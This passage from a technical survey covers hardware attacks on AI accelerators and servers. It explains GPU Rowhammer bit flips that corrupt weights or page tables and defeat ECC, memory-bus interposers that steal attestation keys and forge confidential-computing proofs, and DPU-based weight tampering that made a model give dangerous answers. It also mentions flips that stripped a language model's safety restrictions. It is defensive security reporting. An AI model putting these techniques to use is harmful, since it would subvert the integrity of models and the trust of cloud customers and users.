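In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they caused that NVIDIA's workstation GPUs use eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. The standard code needs nine to detect every double bit flip in a block of that size. If the inference is right, a few double flips should pass as single ones and cause silent errors.

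ECC is optional on these GPUs, and Hu and colleagues report that it is off by default. When on, it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by 3% to 10%.

### How one flip ruins a model

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the number is:

± (1 + fraction / 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

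The number 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent from 14 to 30, which multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. The same flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. When the network multiplies an input by this weight, the product is far larger than everything else in the sum. Weights smaller than 2 always have a zero in this position, so the attacker needs a cell that flips from zero to one. On the A6000 that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, 347 of 379 flips went in that direction.

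Lin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on five image classifiers with 1,000 classes. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker first finds a memory cell that flips, then arranges the GPU's memory so that the victim's weights are stored there. Lin and colleagues report that a single flip reduced each model's accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

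A user would notice such a drop quickly and could repair the model by reloading it. Subtler changes are possible if the attacker can choose several bits. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025) removed a language model's safety restrictions with at most 25 targeted flips. An attacker with only eight known weak cells would have trouble matching them to the right weights, but later attacks found far more weak cells.

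### From GPU memory to the host computer

Three attacks published by April 2026 used flips to alter page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses that a program uses into physical locations in memory. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so Rowhammer can reach them. The attacks work roughly like this:

1. The attacker arranges the memory so that one of their own page-table entries lies on a cell that flips.
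2. The flip changes the location in that entry, which now leads to another of the attacker's page tables instead of to ordinary data.
3. The attacker's program can now write its own page-table entries, and can therefore read and change anything in the GPU's memory.
4. Each entry also specifies whether the location is in the GPU's memory or the host's. By changing this setting, the program can reach the host's memory too.

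Few flips are suitable for this. Hu and colleagues calculate that only 16 of the 128 bits in an entry (12.5%) are useful. The page table also has to be in a different two-megabyte block from the rows that the attacker opens, which in the worst case happens 37.5% of the time. Together, these conditions would leave 4.7% of flips usable. In practice, 9.2% were usable, because the rows that cause a flip are often further away than this calculation assumes.

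GDDRHammer produced more flips by opening the rows on both sides of the target and attacking several parts of the memory at once. On one A6000, which has 384 memory banks, it produced about 95 flips per bank, compared with fewer than three for GPUHammer's method on the same card. Across the vulnerable cards, it averaged 4.65 flips an hour, so a usable one should appear about every 2.3 hours, compared with about every 15 hours at GPUHammer's rate of 0.73 flips an hour. Once the researchers had a usable flip, reaching the host's memory took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

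Wan's *GeForge* describes a similar attack that alters a page directory, one level above the page table that GDDRHammer targets. The attack needs only one suitable bit flip. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips in an RTX 3060, a consumer GPU.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Some Linux systems leave it off by default. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to certain data that NVIDIA's driver uses on the host, and the driver trusts those data. The researchers corrupted them to make the driver write outside its own memory, which gave them full control of the host.

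An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can do serious damage without ever reaching the host. GPUBreach copied cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library while the library was in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. The weights remained correct, so checking them would not detect the attack, as with the trojan in *Evil from Within*.

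### GPUThor

GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all required ECC to be off. GPUThor was the first to defeat ECC on a GPU, mainly by causing many more bit flips.

The earlier attacks opened each important row about as often as each decoy, so most of their accesses went to decoys. Repeating the accesses to the important rows doesn't help, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row to save time. GPUThor uses requests that the GPU doesn't merge. It also shows that the memory's built-in defence acts much less often than researchers had assumed, and it arranges its decoys to match. As a result, it opens the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

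The number of flips rose by much more than a factor of 6.6. A likely reason is that GPUHammer could barely open rows often enough to flip the weakest cells. On the four GPUs tested, these cells needed between 12,300 and 15,800 openings to flip. GPUThor achieved up to 110,000 openings between refreshes, which implies about 17,000 for GPUHammer. GPUThor could therefore flip many stronger cells too.

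The researchers attacked four banks on each GPU for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. In the table, double and triple flips are two or three flips within the same 16 bytes.

| GPU | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
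| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer, compares GPUThor on an A5000 with the original GPUHammer result on an A6000. On the same card, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times more flips. That is still a very large increase, and it brings GPUs close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best attacks have caused in DDR4.

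GPUThor also sped up attacks on page tables. On the A6000, an attack like GPUBreach took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method, including the search for a usable bit flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

### Why more flips defeat ECC

If n flips fall at random among m blocks of memory, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about:

n² / 2m

Four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes. With 94,389 flips, the formula predicts 266 double flips, and the researchers found 306. For the A6000, it predicts 49, and they found 53. Most double flips therefore seem to be coincidences, which become common once there are enough single flips.

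The corresponding formula for triple flips, n³ / 6m², predicts 0.5 for the A5000, where the researchers found two. Ten times as many flips means about 100 times as many double flips and 1,000 times as many triple flips. At the 758 flips per gigabyte that GDDRHammer caused on one A6000, the first formula predicts only 0.2 double flips in the card's 48 GB. Enabling ECC therefore protected well against the attacks before GPUThor.

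### Root access with ECC on

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the A4000, A4500 and A5000 didn't let them switch it on. On the A6000, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected. As in the toy code above, the GPU reported a corrected error, but ECC had flipped a fourth bit.

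An error that the ECC can't correct stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The paper puts the average at about one an hour, although CyberInsider reports one every two hours. If a reset in a cloud takes 0.3 hours, an hourly error would make the GPU unavailable for about 23% of the time:

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

The card also replaces each damaged row with a spare, but has only eight spares per bank. After the ninth such error in one bank, it marks itself as defective and qualifies for a replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

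Lin and colleagues also gained root access, meaning full control of the host's operating system, in two ways. The triple flip did not stop their program, so they could continue as in GPUBreach. With a double flip, the GPU detects the error but takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program. Before then, the program can use the corrupted page table to take over the host, which needed less than one millisecond.

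| Attack | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer, GeForge | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | Off | On |
| GPUThor with a double flip | On | Off |
| GPUThor with a triple flip | On | On |

The attack takes much longer to prepare with ECC on. Finding suitable flips without crashing the GPU took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were usable. The attacker had sole use of the GPU during these tests. The version that also defeats the IOMMU is less certain to work on another card, because it depended on the only triple flip the researchers found with ECC on.

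The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gained root access on all four GPUs with ECC enabled, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000.

All of these attacks are graded *shown on other hardware* because they worked on workstation and consumer GPUs. Cloud companies also rent out workstation GPUs, though, so the distinction is not sharp in practice.

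### GPUs that showed no flips

| GPU | Memory | Attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | GDDR6, according to the researchers | GPUHammer |
| A100 | HBM | GPUHammer |
| RTX 6000 Ada (eight cards) | GDDR6 or GDDR6X (the papers disagree) | GDDRHammer |
| RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor |

The A10, A30, A100, L4 and L40 are data-centre GPUs, so Rowhammer's grade for them is *tried without success*. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7 either, but the GPUThor paper's list of tested GPUs includes none with GDDR7 or with HBM3, the memory in the H100.

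These results may reflect the limits of the attacks more than the strength of the memory. GPUHammer found only 22 flips in four banks of an A6000, while a better method found 57,247 in the same number of banks. GPUThor tested one gigabyte of memory on each of the other GPUs, using methods developed for the A4000 to A6000 series. The newer GPUs may have a different built-in defence, which an attack would need a different set of decoys to get past. Memory makers once claimed, as Hu and colleagues recall, that target row refresh had solved Rowhammer in DDR4, but researchers then broke that defence repeatedly.

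Cards of the same model also vary. Hu and colleagues found flips in 16 of 17 A6000s, and among those 16, the most vulnerable card had 17 times as many flips per gigabyte as the least vulnerable. Someone who had tested only the card without flips might have concluded that the model was safe. Even with a perfect test, finding no flips in eight RTX 6000 Ada cards is weak evidence about other cards of that model. If 30% of them were vulnerable, eight randomly chosen cards would all show no flips about 6% of the time.

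HBM is vulnerable in principle, since Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips in 2023, according to Hu and colleagues. But nobody appears to have caused such flips with a program running on a GPU. HBM3 and GDDR7 have another layer of ECC inside the memory chip, which probably hides single flips. It may not stop multiple flips, since an attack called Phoenix has already succeeded against DDR5 main memory with the same kind of protection.

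Temperature could also affect the results. Lin and colleagues mention it as one possible reason the RTX 3080 had no flips. Heat should help the attacker unless the memory compensates by refreshing more often. No published experiment appears to have measured how temperature changes the number of Rowhammer flips on a GPU.

### NVIDIA's advice and its limits

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with ECC inside their memory chips use it automatically. In August 2026, after GPUThor, NVIDIA expanded its advice. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed the new recommendations on to its members:

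- switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, and check that the IOMMU is working;
- use data-centre GPUs where security matters most;
- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows;
- review which users share a GPU.

OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware weakness. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit an attacker's access to the host. That is true of the double-flip attack, but the triple-flip attack worked with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU also doesn't protect other users' data in the GPU's own memory.

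Monitoring should help, because an attacker looking for double flips will usually cause many single ones first. However, the GPUThor paper reports that the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Rows with miscorrected triple flips also don't trigger a replacement, because the GPU treats those errors as fixed. An operator would have to react to the early rise in corrected errors, although some of those errors will have causes other than an attack.

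Keeping untrusted customers on separate GPUs protects them from one another, but a malicious program on an unshared GPU can still attack the host. A lasting fix requires new memory chips or memory controllers. The researchers suggest counting how often programs open each row and refreshing the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. They also recommend ECC that can correct several flips at once, though it would take up more memory and could slow the GPU further.

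## Attacks through the server around the accelerator

Some attacks target parts of the server other than the GPU and its memory, and the two described here needed no flaw in the accelerator die. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device on a server's main memory. It let them run AI work on an unprotected machine that still passed the checks for a protected one. A year later, the security company Eclypsium changed a model's answers by altering its weights through other chips in an NVIDIA system.

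### What confidential computing promises

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the cloud company that runs the machine. The processor encrypts the data in memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines, and Intel's older SGX protects enclaves. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats among the uses of confidential computing.

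NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors. Data travel encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. The customer checks one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the GPU before trusting the system. NVIDIA offers such a server design for companies that want to run their models on other people's machines without exposing the weights to the host.

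### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory with a method called AES-XTS. Its output, the ciphertext, depends on only three things:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

The address is one of the inputs to the encryption formula, so the same data encrypts to different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext twice. The table shows a program that repeatedly stores a yes or a no at one address, with made-up ciphertexts shortened to two characters. In the last column, the encryption also includes a counter that goes up with every write.

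| Write | Data | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 7F | 7F |
| Second | No | A2 | 31 |
| Third | Yes | 7F | C8 |
| Fourth | Yes | 7F | 05 |

Someone who watches the third column can't decrypt it, but can see that the first, third and fourth values are equal. If they also know from the program's code that the first value was "yes", they know all four. When a value has more than two possibilities, they can record the ciphertext of each one and look up later ciphertexts in that list.

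An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would take up 125 gigabytes in a server with a terabyte of memory, and the processor would also have to protect the counters. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the server method as a step back from the original SGX on PCs, which avoided the server method's weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte.

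### From ciphertext to a signing key

To watch the memory traffic, the researchers built an interposer that fits between a memory module and its socket. Their setup cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, while an earlier study had estimated around $170,000. The old equipment could not keep up with the memory at full speed, so they had to slow the memory down (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

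The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, and the interposer can observe only part of one module. The researchers therefore changed the operating system to place the data they wanted in that part. Once everything is ready, the attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

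The target was an enclave that Intel supplies with its server processors. The enclave uses its private key to certify the keys that sign attestations, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. Each time the enclave signs something, it picks a new secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it splits k into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table of precomputed points. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups.

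Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts as the software filled the table. They then matched the ciphertext from each lookup to an entry, which gave them one piece of k at a time. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key from a single signature. If h is the hash of the signed message, r and s are the two numbers that make up the signature, and n is a public constant, the private key d is:

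d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

With toy values of n = 23, h = 3, r = 6, s = 9 and k = 5, this gives (45 − 3) / 6, or 7. Real keys have about 77 digits, but the calculation takes the same few steps.

The researchers took a key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could use it to sign an attestation for any software on any computer, protected or not.

The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These have a feature that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but the ciphertext can still be read from the wires to the memory. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL takes the same steps whatever the key is, which defeats attacks that measure time but not attacks that compare ciphertexts.

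### A borrowed GPU attestation

The TEE.fail researchers used a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't steal a GPU's signing key, which Gu and colleagues trace to a secret in the silicon.

They tested the idea on dstack, software from a company called Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. In outline, a dishonest operator would proceed like this:

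1. The operator runs the customer's software on an ordinary machine with no protection.
2. The customer asks for proof that the virtual machine is protected. The operator signs a false attestation with the stolen Intel key.
3. The customer asks for the GPU's attestation. The operator gets one from a genuine, correctly configured GPU elsewhere and passes it on.
4. Both signatures are valid, so the customer sends the data.

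The second attestation is true, but it concerns the wrong GPU. It shows that a real NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware produced the signature, not that this GPU is in the customer's server. The customer relies on software inside the protected virtual machine to confirm that, and the operator has replaced that software. A random number in the request would prevent the operator from reusing an old attestation, but the operator could still forward the number to the other GPU and return its answer.

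Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection, so the operator could have read every prompt and answer.

The stolen Intel key can come from a processor that the victim never uses, as with the keys from the glitch attack on AMD's security processor. Keysight (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each processor has its own key, but a customer who receives a valid signature cannot tell whether someone has copied the key used to make it.

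TEE.fail is graded *shown on data-centre hardware* because the researchers used current server processors and a real GPU attestation. It is closest to a side-channel attack, except that the attacker observes ciphertext instead of heat or power. It doesn't change any chip's circuits, as a trojan would, or make any chip calculate or store something wrong, as fault injection would.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

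Researchers published three similar attacks in 2025 and 2026. A passive interposer only records the traffic, and an active one changes it.

| Attack | Memory | Interposer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Stole SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | Read and changed SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Stole attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
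| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active | Took over TDX virtual machines and forged TDX attestations |

WireTap came from the same universities as TEE.fail and used the same dictionary technique. Battering RAM redirected requests for one memory address to the data at another. DDR5, the memory in current servers, uses a different command format that makes this redirection impractical.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found another way to interfere with DDR5. Their interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it, and blocks the error message that would have alerted the processor. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, because the encryption has no counter or other record of which version is the latest. The parts cost $159, and the interposer runs at the memory's full speed, so no slowdown reveals it. Once someone has installed it,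 the attacker can do the rest through software.

On Intel's processors, the researchers used dropped writes to take control of page tables. TDX's trusted firmware fills a new page table with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory, and the attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server.

They used this access in two attacks. In the first, they turned on a victim's debug mode, which allows the host to read the victim's memory. The attacker can't choose what the encrypted setting will decrypt to, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext and the victim continues as before. In the second, they started a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrote the record of its initial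 contents. Intel's firmware then signed an attestation for the version without the backdoor.

Keysight reports that after the DDR4 attacks, Intel said an integrity mode in TDX dealt with the underlying flaw. DDRop suggests this is only partly true. TDX defaults to the weaker of its two modes, and according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the stronger one would stop the debug attack but not the forged attestation.

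DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's processors, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The other three attacks have the same grade as TEE.fail because they worked on server processors, although the DDR4 machines were a generation older. DDRop is closer to fault injection than TEE.fail because it makes a correctly built memory module keep the wrong data. Its two main demonstrations didn't involve a GPU, but a forged TDX attestation made the borrowed GPU attestation work, so DDRop could probably serve the same purpose.

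### Are physical attacks the vendors' problem?

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that TEE.fail worked but said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

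The researchers reply that this leaves out the operator, the person many customers most want protection from. Chuang and colleagues point out that server versions of confidential computing rely on the operator to keep the machine physically secure, although many customers buy them to avoid having to trust the operator. In some cryptocurrency networks, anyone can join with a machine at home if it produces a valid attestation. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator in one such network, BuilderNet, could see other people's transactions early and profit from them.

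De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar argument about ordinary clouds, where a technician with access to the racks could install the interposer, someone could plant one during delivery, or a government could compel a company to allow it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* also argues that customers no longer accept the cloud operator alone as responsible for securing the hardware.

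The vendors' position is more reasonable for a large cloud company with guards and cameras than for a machine in someone's house. At such a company, a technician would have to open the right server unnoticed and have help from someone who controlled its software. But security at the data centre where a customer's work is supposed to run doesn't help if an attacker with a stolen key can send that work to another building.

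What counts as a flaw depends on how the attacker gets in, not on how much damage follows. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only way to read AMD-protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD acknowledged the attack as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for it. In September, *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack with similar results. It redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the processor's start-up checks succeed while important protections remain off.

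Firmware updates can't solve the interposer problem. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption method in existing processors this way. Some cryptocurrency network operators have started to check where a processor is, or to accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. This should stop attackers from using a key stolen from a home computer, but it means trusting a cloud company's physical security again.

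### Changing weights from another chip in the server

Eclypsium's attack doesn't require opening the server. Lyngaas (2026) reported the test for CNN on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, and Scripps News carried the article.

The attack starts from either a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC), two chips that sit beside the main processor. The DPU handles networking and security tasks for the main processor. The BMC is a small computer that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. Many devices in a server, including DPUs, can read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. This makes them fast, but someone who controls such a device may be able to change any program's data.

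The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory, including a model's weights. Eclypsium says this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium also warns of subtler changes, such as a bias towards writing insecure code, in a report quoted by Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*.

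A small change to a language model's scores can have a large effect on its output. The model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding b to one word's score multiplies its odds by e^b, so adding 4 to the score of a word with a 5% probability raises that probability to about 74%. Doing this for every question would soon attract attention, so a careful attacker would look for weights that matter mainly for one subject, and would need to know the model well to find them. The CNN article doesn't name the model or give the number of changed weights, so it is hard to judge how precise Eclypsium's changes were.

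*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration. An NVIDIA spokesperson nevertheless told CNN that the company had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. These protections presumably include the IOMMU, which restricts each device's access to main memory. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them.

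Eclypsium sells a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, so it benefits if customers worry about this kind of attack. But two hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, though one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

Other work supports the first step, gaining control of the DPU or the BMC. In the 2026 conference talk *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael described bypassing secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attacking the host's memory from the DPU. NVIDIA has also described a BMC flaw that it found itself. Its security team used a BMC to rewrite settings in a server's flash memory and turn off the host's secure boot.

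The Eclypsium test is graded *shown on data-centre hardware*, but the researchers needed some protections to be off. It shows that the attack works on a badly configured server, but not how many operators have such servers.

The result resembles the weight-replacing trojan in *Evil from Within*, since the model file on disk can stay unchanged while the accelerator calculates with altered weights. But the attacker uses ordinary chips with the wrong software and doesn't have to change a circuit before manufacture. The memory stores exactly what the DPU writes, so this isn't fault injection either. The interposers do add hardware, but they sit outside the chips, like the extra components that news reports alleged were on Supermicro's server boards.

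Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy would miss the *Evil from Within* trojan, but it should reveal a change made through a DPU, unless the attacker has also altered the program that makes the comparison. Confidential computing should also help, because a DPU without the encryption key can't write chosen weights into a protected virtual machine. Reloading the model would remove the altered weights, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could change them again.

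## Faults in data centres with no attacker

Some chips make calculation errors even though nobody has tampered with them, and these errors can look like sabotage. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. Anyone who suspects an attack on an accelerator has to rule out an ordinary defect first.

### The reports from Google and Facebook

Google discovered faulty processor cores in its servers when a large data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after a change to a software library. The change was correct, but it made servers run some rarely used instructions more often, and a few servers executed them wrongly. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls these cores "mercurial". Manufacturing tests had not detected the defects. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives Google's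 estimate of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. One core made consistent mistakes in AES encryption. It could decrypt its own output, but any other core got gibberish.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single faulty processor at Facebook, now Meta, made files disappear from a database. The system calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped files of size zero. Core 59 of the processor correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142 but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³, so the system skipped some files that weren't empty. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. To find the faulty instruction, engineers cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to 60 that still produced the error. Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines then found hundreds of faulty processors.

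### Errors in AI training

Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators for weeks, so even rare faults become likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unplanned, an average of about one unplanned interruption every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number |
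|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a host | 32 |
| Memory on the GPU die | 19 |
| GPU system processor | 17 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 |
| Other causes | 30 |

GPU problems account for 64% of these counts, though the paper's text gives 58.7%. The list has no category for sabotage, so engineers would probably have recorded a deliberate fault as a faulty GPU.

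Six cases of silent corruption in about 21 million GPU-hours is one per 3.5 million, but the list includes only errors that interrupted training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of continuously checking calculations at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The checks found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At this rate, a training run on 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The rate fell as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

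Other fleets have the same problem. Google sees silent corruption in its TPU clusters every one to two weeks, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new kinds of failure that Meta had to resolve when it began training on large numbers of AMD GPUs.

### Why a defect can look like an attack

Many defects cause errors the same way voltage glitching and heating do, by making a signal arrive too late. A weak transistor leaves one path through the chip with little spare time, so moderate heat, heavy load or a small dip in voltage can cause an error. Meta reports that silent errors depend on a device's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, all of which vary without any attacker. During the Llama 3 run, midday heat changed how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock, and training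 speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day.

Chips can become faulty as they age. Of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked at ByteDance, pre-deployment tests caught only 25%. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. A trojan that made adders wear out early, like the one simulated in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, could produce a similar pattern.

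Natural faults can also seem to come and go. ByteDance's engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model, and a defective GPU made the loss jump suddenly in at least six of them, at different points each time. On two other faulty GPUs, errors became less frequent when the researchers added detailed monitoring, probably because it changed the timing of the work. An investigator who expected sabotage might have mistaken this for a trojan designed to evade inspection.

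The usual measurements don't help to tell the two apart. The faulty GPUs had normal temperatures and clock speeds, and their ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on faulty machines that a cloud company had removed from service with models trained on healthy ones. Zheng and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a model's weights can drift badly while its training loss seems unaffected.

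### Screening tests

Operators look for faulty chips by running calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner does this during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Its Ripple system runs much shorter tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests. Meta says it performs 41% better than testing, but when Zheng and colleagues tried it on GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the faulty ones.

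Standard tests did somewhat better in their comparison, finding between 20% and 37.5%. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight machines known to be faulty and identified two. These were hard cases because all eight had passed screening before entering service.

A test finds a defect only if its data trigger the error. The rarest defect at ByteDance caused an error in about one in 100 million repeats of the workload that had first exposed it. A tester would need about 300 million repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

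A trojan can be much harder to trigger by chance. If each chip tries a billion random combinations a second, testing 100,000 GPUs for an hour has about a 2% chance of setting off a 64-bit trigger on at least one of them, and about a one-in-three-million chance of setting off an 80-bit trigger. A trojan with a well-chosen trigger could therefore pass every screening test for the life of the fleet.

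### Repeating calculations

An operator can look for faulty GPUs by repeating real work and comparing the results, instead of running artificial tests. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which does this when a training run behaves strangely. It splits the GPUs in half, gives both halves the same model and data, and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. Once it finds the group of GPUs that disagrees, a more detailed comparison identifies the faulty one. The software has to add numbers in a fixed order, because rounding would otherwise make healthy GPUs disagree too. ByteDance has found 40 faulty GPUs this way.

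Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, checks for errors continuously. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so AEGIS compares the two versions. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. On one machine it detected a single flipped bit in HBM that ECC had missed.

### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Most of the remaining protection in AEGIS comes from checksums, which can test a large multiplication without repeating it. To multiply matrices A and B, the GPU calculates AB. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then:

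(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

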